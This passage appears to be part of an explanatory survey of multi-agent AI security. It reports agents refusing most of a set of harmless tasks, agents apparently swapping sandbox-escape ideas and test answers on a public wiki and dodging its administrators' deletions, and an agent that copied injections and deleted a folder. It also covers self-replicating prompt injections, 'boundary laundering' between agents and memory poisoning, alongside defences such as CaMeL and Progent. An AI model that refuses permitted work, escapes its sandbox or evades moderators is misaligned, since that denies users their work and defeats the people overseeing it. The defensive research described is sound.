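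People use the term "AI worm" for several different things. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes the original demonstration, a laboratory attack in which a malicious prompt got a model to repeat the prompt in its output. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) studies malicious software that uses a model to break into other computers and install copies of itself. That software spreads through stolen passwords and security flaws, so it doesn't need to manipulate another agent.

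The closest commercial finding to an infectious attack came from OpenAI. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the finding on 25 September 2026. Its automated testing system had found prompt injections that made an agent copy them into emails, files and messages. In one example, the agent also deleted a folder of reports. The tests used GPT-5.5 and research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, so the weakness was not confined to old or very weak models. However, the tests were all simulations, and the published examples show one agent copying an injection rather than a chain of agents infecting each other.

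Cross also reports that a malicious entry in a web form could make Salesforce's agents leak customer data. Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs found the flaw, and Salesforce has fixed it. The attack was ordinary prompt injection, since it did not need to spread between agents.

Agents have used a public website to share ways around their restrictions, apparently without any attacker involved. Over six weeks in 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents, which were probably undergoing internal tests of their hacking abilities, shared test answers and possible ways out of their restricted environment. When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, some agents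 made backup pages with names near the end of the alphabet, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026).

The wiki served as a shared memory that outlasted any one agent's session, which is one of the conditions for an infectious jailbreak. The agents also seem to have had similar goals and to have been looking for such advice. Neither account establishes how many agents changed their behaviour because of what they read and how many already had the same aim. The incident therefore shows that agents can exchange forbidden advice at scale, but not that the advice spread like an infection.

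## How can a system of several agents be protected?

Agents can do harm before any reply reaches the user, so a multi-agent system needs to protect the data its agents read, the tools they use, the memories they keep and the messages they exchange. Some defences are fixed rules that ordinary software can enforce, while others rely on the judgement of another language model, which an attacker may also be able to fool.

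### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, guards against prompt injection by dividing the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request, but no web pages, emails or documents, and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads that outside material and can summarise it or pick out a date, but has no tools. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and can check a security policy before every tool call.

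Suppose the user wants the report on train travel in Portugal emailed to a colleague. The program searches the web, has the second model summarise the pages, and emails the summary. A hidden instruction on one of the pages may distort the summary, but it can't make the program email a stranger, because the planning model finished the program before the system opened the page.

The CaMeL defence stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a system can still be vulnerable when every agent runs CaMeL.

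In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, an orchestrator asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database did not change the first two agents' programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and also sent the data to an outside address. They call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that if agents are free to pass on what their tools return, then in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source, some user request will let untrusted text influence what the system does.

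Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model never reads. The interpreter blocks instructions that depend on a tool's output and keeps the record of each value's origin as the value moves between agents. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model.

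| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from putting CaMeL in each agent. Multi-CaMeL stopped only about nine more of the 4,745 attacks. This result probably understates its value, because the attacks came from a single-agent benchmark and did not specifically target the boundary between agents.

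The protection makes agents less successful at their tasks. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. A planning model must write code for data it can't see, and stronger models seem to do this better.

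Protection is harder still when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because each action depends on what appears there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for the situations it could predict. Their system kept up to 57% of frontier models' normal performance. An attacker could not add actions to the plan, but false information on the screen could steer the agent into a harmful branch.

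### Limiting what agents can do with their tools

By default, an agent can use all its tools and data at any time, even after an attacker has taken control of it (*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, 2025). Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to each tool call.

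A Progent policy lists the permitted tools and the permitted arguments for each. For the Portugal report, it might allow web searches, and emails only to the colleague's address. Software checks every call and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

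A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval. A logic solver makes the comparison, so an attacker who fools the language model can get it to propose wider permissions but can't put them into effect without approval.

On AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o agents succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agents remained about as useful. These tests simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the requests properly, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed a reviewer's approval. Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six specialist agents, and Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

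In that test, one policy covered the whole system. A builder can also give each agent its own policy, such as one that lets the worker in the Portugal pipeline search the web but not send email.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to favour a particular product. It also assumes that the user is honest. If the user asks for something harmful, the language model that writes the policy for the task may allow it. Operators can add fixed rules that the model's policies can't override, and these rules matter more than the policies when the user is malicious.

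### Recording where memories came from

Attackers can sometimes plant entries in an agent's memory by sending it ordinary queries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites one such attack that succeeded in inserting entries 98.2% of the time. Checking the final reply doesn't remove these entries, as Mia and colleagues found with their self-check.

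One defence is to save each memory with a record of where it came from. When an agent retrieves a memory that came from a web page, even months later, the software can treat it as data and not as an instruction. This works only if the record is kept each time the memory is copied or summarised. A summary that combines the user's words with a web page has to count as untrusted. The record also doesn't show whether a memory is true, since a reliable source can be wrong.

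Consistency checks examine an entry's content rather than its source. Software can compare a new entry with the agent's stored entries, or test whether it changes the agent's behaviour in a suspicious way. Such a check may catch a planted entry from a reputable source, but it may also reject accurate new information.

There is little evidence on how well either method works over time. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. Chu also sorted threats into 28 classes by the part of the system they affect and how quickly they act. Seven classes had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those. These counts are approximate because one person did all the sorting.

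### Agents that check other agents

AutoDefense, introduced in 2024, uses a team of agents to screen a model's replies. One agent analyses the intention behind a reply, another infers what the user asked, and a third decides whether to block the reply. The agents don't see the prompt, so a disguised request can't affect them directly. In the original tests, AutoDefense reduced the success rate of a jailbreak on GPT-3.5 from 55.74% to 7.95%.

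In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (June 2025), Wit and Pang tested whether the number of checking agents matters. They collected 1,170 GPT-3.5 replies to three public jailbreaks and had GPT-4.1 label each as harmful or harmless. They then screened the replies with one, two or three GPT-3.5 agents. The table adds up the results for the three jailbreaks.

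| Checking agents | Harmful replies let through (of 521) | Harmless replies blocked (of 649) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 (3%) | 337 (52%) |
| Two | 147 (28%) | 73 (11%) |
| Three | 211 (40%) | 24 (4%) |

Adding agents made the system more lenient, so it blocked fewer harmless replies but let through many more harmful ones. The paper calls blocked harmless replies "false negatives", yet its summary says that multi-agent systems resist jailbreaks better, especially by reducing these errors. Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task may leave no agent with a full view of it. The setups also used different instructions, so the number of agents may not be the only cause.

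The screening took about two seconds per interaction. In a pipeline whose agents exchange 20 messages one after another, checking every message would add about 40 seconds.

AutoDefense still helps with some newer models. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested it against four attacks. It lowered the attacks' average success rate from 32% to 14% on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to 5% on Gemini 3 Flash. Hu and Hooi's own system lowered the averages to 1.6% and 0.3%. When an attack succeeds, one of the system's agents writes a rule describing the form of the attack, and the system applies that rule to later prompts.

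This system needed about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and took 43% longer. Its scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within about two points of the undefended model's. But each test of the defence sent a series of prompts from the same family of attacks, which made rules easy to reuse. The stored rules are also a form of memory, so they need protection from tampering.

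An agent that checks one message at a time can miss a pattern spread across several agents. Rose and colleagues found that detecting secret collusion between agents can require combining signals from several of them, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. A runtime monitor can combine these signals by following messages and tool calls across the system as it runs, and can pause the system if something looks wrong.

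### Finding and curing infected agents

The "cure" image in *Cowpox* displaces the malicious one, but it takes time to spread, and agents can do harm before it reaches them. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, published in May 2026, Ma, Yang and Zhang tested *Cowpox* and found that often nearly every agent had been infected at some point before the outbreak ended. The agents also became more alike because they kept choosing the cure image.

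Ma and colleagues propose that each agent check itself before talking to others. The agent privately simulates conversations between several invented personalities, using its own stored images. In a healthy agent, different personalities tend to choose different images. In an infected agent, they keep choosing the malicious one. The method measures the variety of choices by their entropy:

E = −Σ p ln p

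where p is the share of choices that went to each image. Four different choices give ln 4, or about 1.39, and four identical ones give zero. The method flags an agent as infected if both this number and the variety of its simulated conversations fall below limits set using healthy agents.

If the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the method deletes the newest image. Otherwise it repeatedly splits the image collection in half and tests each part until it has narrowed the problem to three or fewer images, then deletes them. In one test this removed 97.7% of malicious images and kept 80.6% of harmless ones.

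In simulations with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, the method limited the share of agents ever infected over 64 rounds to at most 5.47%. Without a defence, every agent became infected. With most versions of the attack, the method removed every malicious image before the first conversation.

False alarms are a bigger problem than these results suggest. The method caught roughly 95% of infected agents but also wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of healthy ones. If only one agent in 100 were infected, about seven in eight alarms would be false, and each false alarm could make a healthy agent lose some of its memory. The simulations also take time, and using four personalities instead of one doubled the running time.

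The method assumes that healthy agents behave in varied ways, so an agent that repeats one narrow task might look infected. Ma and colleagues tested only image-based attacks, so it is unclear how well the method would work against text-based ones. They argue that an attacker would struggle to make an image that spreads reliably without making the agents' behavior less varied, but they did not test an attack designed to do so.

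### The cost to cooperation

Agents that distrust messages may also reject legitimate ones. Peigné and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025). Their simulated agents worked towards a shared goal while an attacker used one of them to corrupt the rest. They tried general safety instructions and "vaccines", which were false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. These defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents worse at working together.

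Small losses add up in a long task. If agents wrongly reject 3% of legitimate messages and a task needs 20 messages, the chance that they accept all 20 is

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

so nearly half of such tasks would hit at least one wrong refusal. Models can be too suspicious even without an added defence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the test environment with prompt injection.

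CaMeL and Progent partly avoid this drawback because they don't rely on an agent to judge whether a message is suspicious. Their own drawbacks come from inflexible plans and blocked tool calls.

### Hosted models, open weights and ordinary software

A company that builds its agents on a hosted model can use most of these defences without access to the model's internals. Progent checks the agent's tool calls, AutoDefense checks the model's replies, and Ma and colleagues' method needs only an agent's chat history and stored images. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends CaMeL to companies that can't retrain the models they use.

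A company that runs open-weight models can also monitor each agent's activations, or retrain the agents to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained this way, had an attack success rate of 4.8% without other defences, compared with 6.8% for the hosted Claude Sonnet 4. Adding Progent's tool rules lowered the rates to 0.3% and 0.5%, so in this test the rules affected the success rate more than the choice of model did.

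Tool rules can also hold after a jailbreak. If the worker has no permission to send email, it can't send any through the controlled tool, whatever an attacker persuades it to write. CaMeL's limits on what can pass between agents can hold in the same way, as can Progent's requirement for approval before an agent gets wider permissions. Checking agents don't offer this guarantee, because they are language models and may have the same weaknesses as the agents they check.

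Software can enforce these limits only on actions that pass through it. The version of Progent that runs as a separate proxy, for example, can't control tools built into the agent. Tool rules also can't stop a jailbroken agent from writing dangerous instructions in its reply to the user, so the system still needs safety training and classifiers.
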